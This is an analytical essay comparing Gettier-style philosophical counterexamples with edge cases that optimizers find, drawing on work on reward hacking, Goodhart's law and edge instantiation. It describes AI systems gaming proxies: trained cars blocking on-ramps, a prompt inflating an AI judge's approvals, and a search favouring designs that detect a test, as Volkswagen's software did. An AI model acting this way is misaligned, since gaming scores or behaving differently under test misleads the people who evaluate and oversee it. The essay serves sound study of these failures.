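# Whether edge cases found by optimizers resemble philosophers' contrived counterexamples

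## What is being compared

Something can satisfy a definition without being the kind of thing that whoever wrote it had in mind. Philosophers have collected such counterexamples for as long as they have written definitions. The most famous modern ones come from Edmund Gettier, an American philosopher who in 1963 used two short stories to attack a common definition of knowledge. Since the early 2000s, artificial intelligence researchers have built up their own collection from optimizers, which are processes that search among options and keep those that score higher on a stated measure. Training an AI system by reward is one such process, and it often produces behaviour that scores very well but that nobody wanted.

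Both collections record mismatches between what people mean and what they write down. It is less clear whether the mismatches are of the same kind, because Gettier's stories depend on luck and an optimizer does not seem to be a source of luck.

### Two overlapping sets

An old joke about Plato illustrates much of the comparison. Plato defined man as a featherless animal with two feet, and his audience applauded. Diogenes the Cynic plucked a fowl, carried it into the lecture room and introduced it as Plato's man. According to the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius (not the Cynic), the words "having broad nails" were then added to the definition (*Vitae philosophorum*, trans. R. D. Hicks, 1925).

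A concept and its definition can be drawn as two overlapping circles. The first holds everything that falls under the concept, which is what people mean by a word or want from a task, whether or not anyone has written it down exactly. The second holds everything that meets the definition, which is any stated test for the concept. In Plato's case, the first circle holds human beings and the second holds featherless bipeds, and almost everything an Athenian was likely to meet in either circle lay in both. A gap case is anything that lies only in the second circle, as the plucked fowl does. Adding broad nails to the definition shrinks the second circle to exclude the fowl, but does not show that no gap cases remain.

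A definition can also fail by leaving out real instances. Defining humans as bipeds, for example, excludes a man who has lost a leg. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Gettier Problem and the Definition of Knowledge* (2014) separates counterexamples that challenge whether a definition's conditions are necessary from those that challenge whether they are sufficient. The philosopher Colin Radford gave an example of the first kind for knowledge in 1966, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) retells. Albert thinks he is guessing in a quiz on English history, yet he gets most of the answers right, including the year Queen Elizabeth died. Radford held that Albert knows the date without believing it. If he is right, a definition that requires belief excludes some real knowledge. Engineers have the same problem when a grader rejects good work, but a search for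 high scores leads away from such cases because they score badly. Any overlap between what optimizers and philosophers have found is therefore among the gap cases.

How much a gap case matters depends on what the definition is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) calls a definition extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples and intensionally adequate if it has no possible ones. Philosophers who analyse knowledge hold themselves at least to the stricter standard, so a case that has never happened counts as much as one that has. An engineer can tolerate a possible gap case as long as no search ever reaches it.

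### The ten coins

Gettier attacked the definition of knowledge on which a person knows something exactly when it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer had each published a version in the 1950s. The justification condition excludes lucky guesses. If someone feels sure for no reason that a coin will land tails, and it does, they did not know that it would.

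In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) imagines that Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his own pocket without knowing it. His belief is true and he has good evidence for it, but hardly anyone would say he knew it.

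The story depends on two assumptions, both of which Gettier states. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false, as Smith is when he believes that Jones will be hired. The second is that a person who correctly deduces something from a justified belief is justified in believing that too. If both assumptions are true, Smith's belief meets the whole definition.

The pattern is much older than 1963. Around 770 the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described people looking for water on a hot day who take a mirage for water, walk to the spot, and find real water there under a rock.

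The plucked fowl is a cruder counterexample than Smith's case, because any plucked fowl would have worked on any day. Smith's belief is true only because he happens to get the job and to be carrying ten coins, two facts outside his evidence. Gettier describes the belief in his other case as true "by the sheerest coincidence". So only some of philosophy's contrived counterexamples depend on accident, and these, the Gettier cases, are the hardest to match with anything an optimizer finds.

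### Searching for a high score

Optimizers need something to measure, and what people want is usually hard to measure, so designers use a proxy, a measurable stand-in. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give an example from a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with many human drivers. The designer wants short commutes for everyone and uses average speed as the proxy. This is sensible because higher average speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive as they usually do. Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy as a measure whose score correlates with the true score across the situations that some ordinary way of behaving, the "base policy", leads to.

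They then trained the self-driving cars to maximize average speed. The cars learned to block the on-ramps, which raised the average by keeping highway traffic flowing freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The trained policy did about 25 times worse on total commute time than a standard model of human driving. Researchers call this reward hacking when the measure is a reward or score used to train or grade an AI system, as it was here.

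Because scores come in degrees, one circle now holds the options that score above some threshold, and the other holds the options people would be content with. The blocked on-ramp is in the first circle and far outside the second.

Search can make rare outcomes common. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI safety, illustrates this with random numbers in *Optimization Amplifies* (2018), and the same reasoning applies to a faulty grader. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is worthless but gets a higher mark than any good answer. Someone who draws a single answer at random will almost never see it. Someone who draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest mark will end up with a worthless answer with probability 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which is 63% for 10,000 draws and over 99% for 50,000. This happens even if nobody knows about the fault. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing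 Sight of the Task*, notes that retaining high scorers is enough to concentrate an optimizer's output on the evaluator's mistakes. In a working system Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised the rate at which an AI judge approved a model's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the vocabulary the judge favoured. The model's precision at its actual task, identifying defects, did not change.

The arithmetic changes if the worthless answer only ties with good ones. Suppose one answer in ten is good and also gets full marks. Then a search that picks at random among the top scorers returns the worthless answer about one time in a thousand, however long it runs. Rare errors dominate the results when they outscore good answers or are easier to produce.

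An optimizer also differs from an opponent who wants the definition to fail. For example, an honest option might score 9 and be worth 9, a hollow one might score 10 and be worth 3, and a sabotaged one might score 8 and be worth nothing. The optimizer picks the hollow option because it has the highest score. The opponent picks the sabotaged one because its score exceeds its worth by the most. Without the hollow option, the optimizer would pick the honest one, while the opponent would still pick the sabotaged one. Wahi states formally that maximizing the proxy score is not generally the same as maximizing the gap between proxy and true score.

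A search can find the kind of case an opponent would design, even when there is no opponent. In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), Stuart Armstrong first imagines a malicious AI that designs a future world to pass every check people have thought of while containing as much harm as possible. He then removes the AI from the scenario. Such worlds are still possible, so an unconstrained search through all possible worlds could return one.

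### The two views

One view is that Gettier cases need a coincidence that an optimizer's score doesn't reward. The best support for this view comes from Zagzebski's *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems* (1994), which describes a Gettier case as bad luck that breaks the link between justification and truth, followed by good luck that makes the belief true anyway. Zagzebski was writing only about knowledge, but part of her argument is relevant to optimizers. If a systematic feature of the situation explained why the justified belief went wrong, philosophers could add that feature to the definition of knowledge, so Gettier cases have to depend on luck. An optimizer, by contrast, keeps an option because of features that reliably raise its score. In a search for justified true beliefs, the luck of Gettier's Smith wouldn't raise the score, because his belief and the belief of someone who really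 knows are both true and justified. The search would mostly return ordinary knowledge because it is much more common.

The opposing view is that optimization finds exactly the places where a definition fails to match its concept, and that it hardly matters whether a philosopher finds them by imagination or a machine by search. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute this to compression. A score reduces many things people care about to one number, so quite different behaviours can receive the same score. A valid proof and a fabricated argument, for example, may get equal marks. Training then pushes the system towards the behaviours that the score misjudges, because high marks are easier to get there. This answers the argument from ties, since training can favour the fabricated argument for being easier to produce even when it scores no higher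 than the proof. In *Edge instantiation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further, arguing that on many problems the highest-scoring solution tends to be extreme and unnatural, so the bad result is not a random pick from an ambiguous set. Abram Demski and Garrabrant make a similar point in *Embedded Agency* (2019), where typical outputs are safe from this kind of failure but optimizing too hard produces atypical ones.

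Maier, Maier and David (2025) make the boldest recent statement in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They hold that nobody can in practice translate a developer's intent perfectly into a formal objective, so some error is inevitable, and that people cannot tell in advance which errors are harmless and which will fail under strong optimization. The inevitability of error alone would not prove much. Wahi gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. Every score is wrong, but the proxy still ranks the options correctly, so searching on it does no damage. The argument in *Take Goodhart Seriously* therefore depends mainly on the claim that people cannot tell harmless errors from harmful ones in advance.

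Much of this disagreement depends on whether the gap case has an advantage that a search can detect, either a higher score or less effort. The blocked on-ramp has such an advantage, but it is hard to see what advantage ten coins in the wrong pocket could have.

### Four respects of resemblance

Smith's belief and the blocked on-ramp both lie in the gap, but all gap cases do by definition. A substantive resemblance would have to go further, in one or more of four respects: how the cases originate, how often they occur under ordinary conditions, what is missing from them, and how readily competent judges agree that they fail.

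Origin means whether an accident or a systematic cause put the case in the gap. This depends on how the case comes about in its own world, not on how somebody thought of it. Gettier chose the ten coins on purpose, but within the story Smith has ten coins by accident. A fair test is to run the case again and see whether it still falls in the gap. If Smith had nine coins in his pocket, his belief would simply be false. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained their traffic policy with five different random seeds, the true score collapsed every time.

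Both cases are rare before optimization. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* points out that few of anyone's actual justified true beliefs are Gettier cases, and Laidlaw and colleagues remark that human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp. Optimization made blocking the ramp a settled policy, but nothing comparable happens in Smith's case. A comparison of frequencies therefore has to specify whether it means before or after optimization. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) sums up the AI literature on the later stage as finding that the gap between the proxy and the goal widens with optimization pressure, and that this gap is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimizer's intent.

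A counterexample or edge case may lack the wanted outcome itself or only the right link to it. Zagzebski says that knowledge requires reaching the truth by the right cognitive path. Smith reaches the truth, but not by that path. The commuters on the ramp lack the outcome the designer wanted, and no account of how the cars came to behave that way would make up for it. This difference does not cleanly separate philosophers' counterexamples from optimizers' edge cases, though it seems deep. The plucked fowl is not a human being, so it belongs with the ramp. A model that gives the correct answer to a sum after fabricated reasoning has the outcome without the right link, so it is closer to Smith.

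Judges readily agree about the fowl and the car parked across the on-ramp, because anyone who understands what people wanted can see, without a trained intuition, that they did not get it. Almost all epistemologists agree with Gettier about the ten coins, but they agree less about marginal cases. In one well-known variant, a driver looks at a real barn in a district full of convincing barn fronts, and some epistemologists doubt that this is a genuine Gettier case. Hetherington (2016), in *Gettier problem*, reports that philosophers now also question whether the standard intuitions about such cases are as well justified as they long seemed.

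## 1963 to 1994: how philosophers build counterexamples

Philosophers responded to Gettier by adding conditions to the definition of knowledge, and others then found counterexamples to those conditions. One early repair required that the belief not rest on a false premise. This excludes the ten coins case, because Smith reasons from the false premise that Jones will get the job. But in 1967 Brian Skyrms found a case in which every premise is true (retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*). Pete knows that Sure-Fire matches have always lit when struck, so he believes that the one in his hand will light. It does, but it is the first defective Sure-Fire match ever, and it lights only because a freak burst of radiation ignites it at that moment. *Gettier Across Cultures* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2015) reports that dozens of repairs have been proposed and none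 has won wide acceptance.

The philosophers in this contest were searching too, but as opponents who wanted the definition to fail.

### Bad luck, then good luck

In 1994 Zagzebski argued that no repair of this kind could succeed. She gave a procedure for building a counterexample to any definition of knowledge as true belief plus some further condition, such as justification, a reliable way of forming beliefs, or properly working faculties. The procedure works as long as the condition makes truth likely without guaranteeing it.

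The philosopher starts with a belief that fully meets the further condition but is false. Such beliefs must exist, since otherwise the condition would guarantee truth. The philosopher then changes the story so that the belief is true because of some fact unrelated to why the person holds it. The person's evidence is the same as before, so the belief still meets the further condition. It now meets the whole definition, but the person is right only by accident.

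In Zagzebski's most careful example, Dr Jones has a patient, Smith, with all the symptoms of virus X. A blood test shows very high levels of antibodies against it, and no other known virus fits the symptoms, so Jones concludes that Smith has virus X. In the first version she is wrong. An unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and Smith's unusual biochemistry has kept his antibodies high since an old infection. In the second version Smith has also just caught virus X, too recently for it to have affected his symptoms or antibodies. Jones's diagnosis is now true, but the new infection produced none of her evidence for it.

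Zagzebski designed the details to get past the existing repairs. Everything Jones relies on is true, so a ban on false premises does not exclude the case. Another popular repair required that no further fact would undermine the belief if the person learned of it. Zagzebski replies that a strict version of this rule excludes every false belief, because some fact always counts against a falsehood, and so the rule implicitly guarantees truth. A looser version allows Jones's original mistake, and the procedure then produces a counterexample as before.

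The two pieces of luck also explain why such cases are rare. Suppose the further condition makes a belief 99% likely to be true, and an unrelated fact makes true one in a hundred of the beliefs that would otherwise be false. Then about one in 10,000 beliefs that meet the condition is a Gettier case. Searching for justified true beliefs would not raise that rate.

### Why the mistake has to be luck

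The coincidence view rests mainly on Zagzebski's claim that the original mistake has no systematic cause. If Dr Jones, for example, went wrong because of a faulty brand of blood test, philosophers could add a condition that excludes faulty tests. If they did this for every describable source of error, the conditions would together guarantee truth, but Zagzebski assumes that they do not. The remaining errors therefore have no systematic description, so a search has nothing to select for.

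But the argument applies to a definition that already excludes every describable source of error, and the definitions people use are incomplete. The flaw in average speed can be stated in one sentence, and the designers could have corrected the measure for it, but they had not. Zagzebski shows that a describable flaw could be repaired, but a search can exploit it until somebody does so. A search could also exploit a regularity too complicated for anyone to put into words, which would look like luck to the person writing the definition.

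Zagzebski considers closing the gap between justification and truth by making justification so strict that no false belief could have it. Few philosophers accept such a strict requirement for knowledge. Engineers can sometimes make a check this strict. For example, a program that recomputes a sum will never pass a wrong total, but it doesn't check how anyone arrived at that total.

### Barns, sheep and software

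The fake barns, which Alvin Goldman made famous in 1976, are a harder test for the coincidence view. In Zagzebski's version, the residents of a district have built three barn façades for every real barn to look more prosperous. A driver who doesn't know this looks at a real barn and thinks "That's a fine barn". Zagzebski counts two accidents. The driver's eyesight, normally good enough to spot a barn, is unreliable in this district, and the driver happens to be looking at a real barn.

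Only the glimpse of the real barn is luck in the sense that matters for a comparison with optimizers, though from the driver's point of view the façades are an accident too. The façades had a purpose, and another driver would encounter them the following week. If the drive were repeated with a glance at one barn-like object chosen at random, the façades would be there every time, but the driver would form a true belief only a quarter of the time.

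Zagzebski's other examples show that her procedure requires little of the original mistake, which can arise with or without deception. In one, taken from Gettier's second case, a man lies about owning a Ford, and she calls it bad luck to be his victim. In another, which involves no deception, Mary sees a man in her husband's usual chair in dim light and takes him for her husband. The man is her husband's brother, whom she believes to be in Australia, and her husband is sitting unseen across the room. So "luck" here means that good evidence failed this person on this occasion, even if somebody else arranged the failure.

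The façades resemble the blocked on-ramp more than the driver's belief does. If travellers judge a district by the barns they can see from the road, a façade raises the score for less money than a barn. Each façade is a gap case for the test "looks like a barn from the road", and people trying to score well on that test put it there. The driver's true belief is a by-product that doesn't raise the score. Pressure to look good can therefore produce the deceptive surroundings of a Gettier case, but something else has to supply the true belief.

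The philosopher John Turri removes even that coincidence in a case from *In Gettier's wake*. He starts from an older story by Chisholm, in which Shep sees a dog disguised as a sheep, concludes that there is a sheep in the field, and is right because a real sheep is standing behind the dog. Turri then supposes that the dog shows itself to Shep only when a real sheep is nearby, and keeps him away from any other lookalike. Shep's conclusion is now reliably true, though he still reaches it by mistaking a dog for a sheep. Turri thinks it would be very surprising if Shep had knowledge in this version but not in the original.

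Someone who defines knowledge as reliably formed true belief can reply that Shep does know. The story is so odd that neither verdict should carry much weight. Still, it shows that the coincidence view assumes nothing in the situation selects for true conclusions while leaving the bad reasoning alone. A training process that rewards only correct answers might do what the special dog does.

Gettier cases also arise where nothing is selecting for them. In *The three-page paper that shook philosophy*, the programmer James Somers (2019) recalls that colleagues at a company where he used to work called certain bugs "gettiers". He once released a small change to how a search box behaved when the user pressed Enter, and afterwards the cursor no longer appeared in the box when the page loaded. He correctly concluded that his release had broken this feature, but the cause was a colleague's change to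 the underlying framework, included in the same release, and not his own edit. In his other example, email notifications stopped just after someone had changed the email code in a way that seemed to explain the failure. The real cause was an outside mail service that had gone down at almost the same time.

Somers admits that a philosopher might not accept these as true Gettier cases. The email example is weaker because a Gettier case needs a true belief, and if the outage stopped the emails, the belief that the code change stopped them is false. The search box example fits well, and it arose without any search for counterexamples. Many people were changing one shared system at once, so two plausible causes of the same symptom easily occurred together. Somers thinks programmers meet such situations unusually often, which suggests that Gettier cases become more common where more things happen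 at once, whether or not anyone is optimizing.

### Counterexamples that need no luck

Many of philosophy's most contrived counterexamples involve no coincidence. One of the best known, from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is aimed at the view that the right act is whatever produces the greatest total happiness. Nozick imagines a utility monster, a being that gains far more happiness from whatever other people give up than those people lose. Suppose a thousand people have ten units of happiness each, and every unit they give up becomes a hundred for the monster. If they sacrifice everything, the total rises from 10,000 to a million. The view therefore implies that they ought to sacrifice everything, which most people find absurd.

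The other is the experience machine, which targets the view that a life is good to the extent that it feels good from the inside. A person floats in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain and has the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend. The machine can supply any experience the person would like, so on this view a life in the tank is better than almost any life outside it. Nozick expected his readers to refuse to enter the tank.

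Both cases increase the quantity named in the definition until the result no longer resembles what the definition was for. They would come out the same way every time. An optimizer told to maximize total happiness, with a utility monster among its options, would feed the monster, because that scores highest. One version of the machine already reads like an optimizer's solution. In *Common sense is not a good guide to reality*, the philosopher Edouard Machery lists among famous thought experiments the question of whether to plug all of humanity into a machine that maximizes total pleasure.

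However, a search can return only what is among its options, and nobody has found a utility monster. People also disagree about the verdicts. A committed utilitarian can say that sacrificing others to the monster would be right and that common opinion is mistaken. If so, the monster is not a gap case.

Donald Davidson's 1973 example of a climber shows a different kind of failure. Davidson was discussing the idea that people act intentionally when a desire and a belief both give them a reason to act and cause them to do so. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His desire and belief have caused what they gave him a reason to do, but he has not dropped the man intentionally.

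The climber's story contains one odd causal step and no second accident to cancel it. If his nerves are bad enough, the same thing will happen on every mountain. Odd causal steps also cause trouble for causal definitions of knowledge. Goldman proposed in 1967 that a person knows a fact only if the fact causes their belief in it. Turri responds with a case in which a farmer disguises the dog because there is a sheep in the field. The sheep then causes Shep's belief that a sheep is there, by way of the farmer and the dog, but Shep still does not seem to know it.

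Like Gettier's Smith, the climber gets the right result without the right link to it. In the ten-coins case, the missing link goes together with the lack of a stable cause, but a stable cause can produce everything that happens in the climber's case. The climber is therefore a better model than the ten coins for anything an optimizer might turn up. A process that scores only results gives the same score to a climber who lets go on purpose and one who loses his nerve.

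### The idle backup

In 1969, Harry Frankfurt challenged the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. In a common retelling of his case, Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so. Without her knowledge, a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot if she had decided not to. The chip never activates. Alice could not have done otherwise, but she seems fully responsible. The principle wrongly excludes a real instance of responsibility, so this is the reverse of a gap case.

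The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan adapted the idea to a definition of optimization. Under that definition, a system is optimizing for a goal if the goal is better achieved than it would be if the system did not exist or its parts were randomly rearranged. Filan had already challenged the definition with gap cases such as a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without optimizing for anything. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, he describes a good Go player thinking hard about how to win. Unknown to the player, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind them and would take over and do better if they vanished or began to play badly. Removing the player would therefore raise that side's chance of winning, so under the definition the player is not optimizing to win, though they plainly are.

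It is hard to see why a search would arrange this, since the master's presence has no effect on the moves. A search for ways to win the game would have Shin play. A commenter on Filan's piece makes a similar argument against the counterexample itself: if the only goal is for that side to win, then failing to let Shin play is a failure of optimization, and the player is better described as trying to win unaided. But the player does not know that Shin is there, and the commenter concedes that their own approach has difficulty handling honest mistakes of this kind.

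Backups in general are less unusual than Filan's. If a hospital's main generator were removed, a standby generator would keep the lights on, so under the definition the main generator would seem to contribute nothing to keeping them on. People who want reliability routinely build such arrangements, with no interest in fooling a definition. Filan's backup is better than the thing it backs up and sits idle anyway, which neither reliability nor a high score requires.

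The situation changes if someone wants the definition to give the wrong answer. A builder who had to show that a machine was not pursuing some goal could attach an equally good backup, so that removing the machine would make no difference. A search that rewarded designs for passing the test could find the same design.

### Changing state under test

C. B. Martin's paper on dispositions appeared in the same issue of *The Philosophical Quarterly* as Zagzebski's on Gettier. Martin argued against the natural idea that a wire is live if it would conduct electricity when a conductor touched it. Hájek quotes his counterexample in *Minkish dispositions*. A dead wire is attached to a machine, the electro-fink, that detects when a conductor touches the wire and instantly makes the wire live for as long as the contact lasts. The untouched wire is dead, but it meets the condition because it would conduct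 if touched. Martin also describes a "reverse cycle", in which the machine makes a live wire go dead when a conductor touches it.

The example looks highly artificial, but the reverse version is almost ordinary. In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), David Lewis drops the requirement that the machine react instantly, so any fast and sensitive circuit-breaker will do if it cuts the current before anyone is electrocuted. Hájek argues that no such machinery is needed. If a fragile glass has a 90% chance of breaking when struck, it is false that it would break if struck, because it might survive, but the glass is still fragile. A definition with an elaborate counterexample may therefore fail in ordinary cases too, and the philosopher may have chosen the most striking case.

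Hájek's glass and Lewis's circuit-breaker are both everyday equivalents of the live wire that goes dead, which the definition wrongly excludes. The best everyday equivalent of the dead wire that comes alive is a car that turns on its full emissions controls only during an emissions test. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes software that did this in diesel Volkswagens, Audis and Porsches by detecting when the car was being tested. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard.

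Volkswagen's cars closely resemble Martin's wire, because in both cases the test brings about the state it is meant to detect. The wire is dead until someone checks whether it is live, and the cars ran their full emissions controls only when tested. Martin's story doesn't explain why anyone would build an electro-fink, but Volkswagen had a reason to build its software, which let the cars meet the required standard in the laboratory without running the full controls in normal driving. Engineers designed the software deliberately, but a blind search that rewarded only test results would favour the same design if the car could detect the test and running the controls all the time had some drawback.

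The Volkswagen case is the period's strongest example of a philosopher's contrived case later arising from pressure to score well. It came to light through an independent analysis of emissions in use, and more runs of the official test would have found nothing. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that researchers at West Virginia University raised the alarm in 2014 after that analysis, and that the regulator issued its notice of violation in September 2015.

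### How far people agree

A counterexample works only if people agree on the verdict. Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich cast doubt on this agreement for Gettier cases in 2001, when they reported that most of their participants with East Asian and South Asian backgrounds thought the person in a Gettier case did know. Each of those groups had only 23 people.

In a 2015 study, Machery and colleagues surveyed 521 people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan in their own languages. In one story, Paul's wife has not come home. He phones a hospital, hears that a patient with her name has been admitted, and rushes out. The patient is a different woman, but his wife is in another hospital after a heart attack. The researchers analyzed only the answers of the 245 people who thought the beliefs in the stories were justified, because a story is not a Gettier case to someone who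 thinks the belief is unjustified. One question asked whether the person knows, or feels like they know but does not actually know. Across the four countries and two Gettier stories, between 64.9% and 94.6% chose the second answer.

In *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, Machery, Stich and colleagues later tested Paul's story at 24 sites in 17 languages, with a final sample of 2,230 people. On a similar question, majorities at all sites but one, a group of only 21 Bedouins in Israel, denied that Paul knew. Those majorities were typically between about 70% and 90%. Answers were much more mixed when the researchers simply asked whether Paul knew. Majorities in France, Italy, Iran and Lebanon, and among the Bedouins, said that he did, and at about half of the sites opinion was split too evenly to establish a majority either way.

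So the wording matters, and it is not obvious which wording is fairer. Machery and colleagues prefer the contrasting answers because people sometimes say "he knew" when they mean only that he felt sure. But offering the option that he only thought he knew may suggest it to people who would not have thought of it. The odds of denying knowledge were two to three times as high among people who solved all three problems on a short reasoning test as among those who solved none, which favours the philosophers' verdict.

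Verdicts on barn-type cases are weaker. Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested three stories in which someone picks out a real object among convincing fakes on more than 4,700 people in 19 regions. Participants were 1.86 times more likely to attribute knowledge when there were no fakes. An earlier and much smaller experiment with one of the stories had found no reliable difference, and that story produced the smallest effect in the replication. Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey, in *Authentic and Apparent Evidence Gettier Cases Across American and Indian Nationalities*, also found signs that people are less willing to attribute knowledge when the evidence is only apparent than when it is authentic, though some results differed between the two countries.

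Most people share the verdict on a well-chosen Gettier case, but 10 to 30% do not. It seems unlikely that as many of the drivers stuck on the on-ramp would call their commute short.

People may also agree and still be wrong. In *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, Irikefe discusses Robert Cummins's 1998 objection that philosophers have no independent way to check their intuitions about knowledge, whereas astronomers could check Galileo's telescope by pointing it at objects whose size and distance they already knew. Irikefe replies that this standard is too strict because eyesight would fail it too, since an optician who tests a patient's eyes also relies on eyes. The traffic experiment seems to have an independent check, since Laidlaw and colleagues could compare average speed with total commute time. But they relied on a judgment about what people want from a road when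 they chose commute time as the standard.

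## From 2001: the argument that optimization pushes outcomes to the edge of a definition

Philosophers found their counterexamples by deliberately looking for cases where a definition fails. In the 2000s, writers on advanced AI began to argue that a machine optimizing only for a high score on a definition would also find such cases.

The argument grew out of a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) doubted that rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics could control machines far more intelligent than people. Rules are always ambiguous, and he worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted to give the machines emotions instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build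 what those machines had learned into more powerful machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever the more powerful machines had been doing.

Hibbard warned that a badly chosen measure could go wrong. A machine that maximized average human happiness might learn behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people, which would raise the average. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought Hibbard's own proposal had the same weakness. In a 2006 draft of a book chapter, he asked whether a powerful machine with such values would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

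Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer more accurate than any human. He argued that such a recognizer would not mistake a molecular picture for a happy person, because people can easily tell them apart.

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky replied that the examples used to train the recognizer don't settle the question. Suppose they are photographs of smiles, frowns, cats and boats. Two ways of sorting things could fit every photograph, even though only one counts a molecular smiley face as a smile. How the machine generalizes determines which one it adopts. People reject the molecular face because they know what they want the machine to do. For a different purpose, such as sorting artworks, they would count the Mona Lisa's painted smile as a smile.

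This is a good answer to Hibbard's point about accuracy. A recognizer can be more accurate than people on ordinary faces and still be unreliable on objects that nobody has photographed, and a powerful search may well find such objects.

Yudkowsky also argued that a perfect recognizer of smiles would not be enough. While the machine was weak, it could produce smiles only by pleasing people. Once it was strong enough, it could wire a face into a permanent smile and make copies. Those faces really would be smiling, so the error would lie in using smiles to stand for happiness, not in the definition of a smile. Hibbard's proposal also included voices and body language, which would be harder to fake together, but they too are only signs of happiness.

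### Why the best score lies at an edge

The smiley faces are tiny because a machine maximizing their number from a limited supply of matter should make each one as small as it can. Halving a face's height, width and depth yields eight times as many from the same material. Nobody asked for small faces, but the measure is based on their number and leaves out their size.

The tiny faces are Yudkowsky's first example of edge instantiation, the tendency of the highest-scoring solution to be extreme. A machine that maximizes the number of smiles would make them whenever it could, not only when it read an ambiguous word oddly.

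The computer scientist Stuart Russell stated the general principle in an online discussion that the philosopher Sven Neth quotes in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). When an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, a system that optimizes it will often set the other variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the solution. For example, maximizing human safety could reduce human freedom to nothing. The utility monster is another example, since total happiness leaves out how the happiness is shared.

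Russell's "often" is needed because optimization moves an omitted variable only if doing so improves the score. Smaller faces save material, so optimization shrinks them. If every colour cost the same, the search would not push colour toward an extreme.

Yudkowsky uses the story of the Sorcerer's Apprentice to argue that the natural response, forbidding the bad solution, tends to expose another one. A machine's owner tells it to fill a cauldron, expecting it to add four buckets of water and stop. But its score rises with the amount of water, so it floods the workshop. The owner then forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material. It stays within the limit by building small helpers, which build more helpers, and these flood the workshop.

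Next the owner changes the score, giving full marks for four buckets and nothing extra for more. The machine might be 99.9% sure of full marks after filling the cauldron once, but it could raise this to 99.99% by having helpers keep filling it in case something removes the water. So the owner tells it to accept any plan with a 99.9% chance of success. Both pouring four buckets and flooding the workshop meet that threshold, and which one the machine chooses may depend on an earlier step in its planning. For instance, if that step favours plans that take up little disk space and the flooding plan happens to be shorter, the machine floods the workshop again.

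Each patch removes some options without changing the reason the best one was extreme. The score, or the chance of getting it, still rises until it reaches some limit, so the best remaining option tends to lie at another limit. Epistemologists also met new counterexamples when they repaired the definition of knowledge, but Zagzebski's procedure for constructing them needs a new accident each time, while a search only has to move to the option with the next-highest score.

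The last patch is the hardest to get around. The flood returns only if some step in the planning happens to favour it, and a designer might avoid that. Yudkowsky presents the claim about patches as a hypothesis and says the problem is much less severe for less advanced agents. For example, a machine that can only carry a bucket cannot build helpers. The hypothesis also depends on human values being complicated. If they were simple enough to write down in full, the highest-scoring outcome would be the one people wanted.

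### Four ways for a measure to fail

Economists know a broader version of this problem as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it. These mechanisms produce quite different cases in which the measure departs from the goal, and only one mechanism tends to produce strange cases.

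In the regressional version, the measure equals the goal plus random error. Picking the highest scores also selects for large positive errors, and this happens with any inexact measure. If goal and error both follow bell curves of the same width, centred on zero, an option that scores 4 is worth only 2 on average. A typical gap case is an ordinary option whose score was too high, such as a mediocre applicant who interviewed unusually well.

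Here a search does select for luck, which complicates the coincidence view. If the employer interviewed everyone again, this applicant would probably do worse, though somebody else would probably get lucky. This luck differs from Gettier's because the applicant's good day puts a weaker candidate above better ones, while Smith's coins give his belief no advantage over real knowledge.

Edge instantiation is a kind of extremal failure. In such a failure, a measure tracks a goal under the ordinary conditions where people observed it, but a search for high scores leads to conditions where it no longer does. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit, so the usual relation between the reading and the damage no longer holds. The relation may also have been only a simplification, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a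 curve. The gap cases include molecular smiley faces and cars parked across an on-ramp.

A causal failure occurs when somebody acts on the measure in a way that bypasses the goal. For example, a teacher can raise marks by altering them in the register, without teaching anyone anything. The gap case is a good mark with no learning behind it, and it can look normal, as it would if the teacher changed a B to an A.

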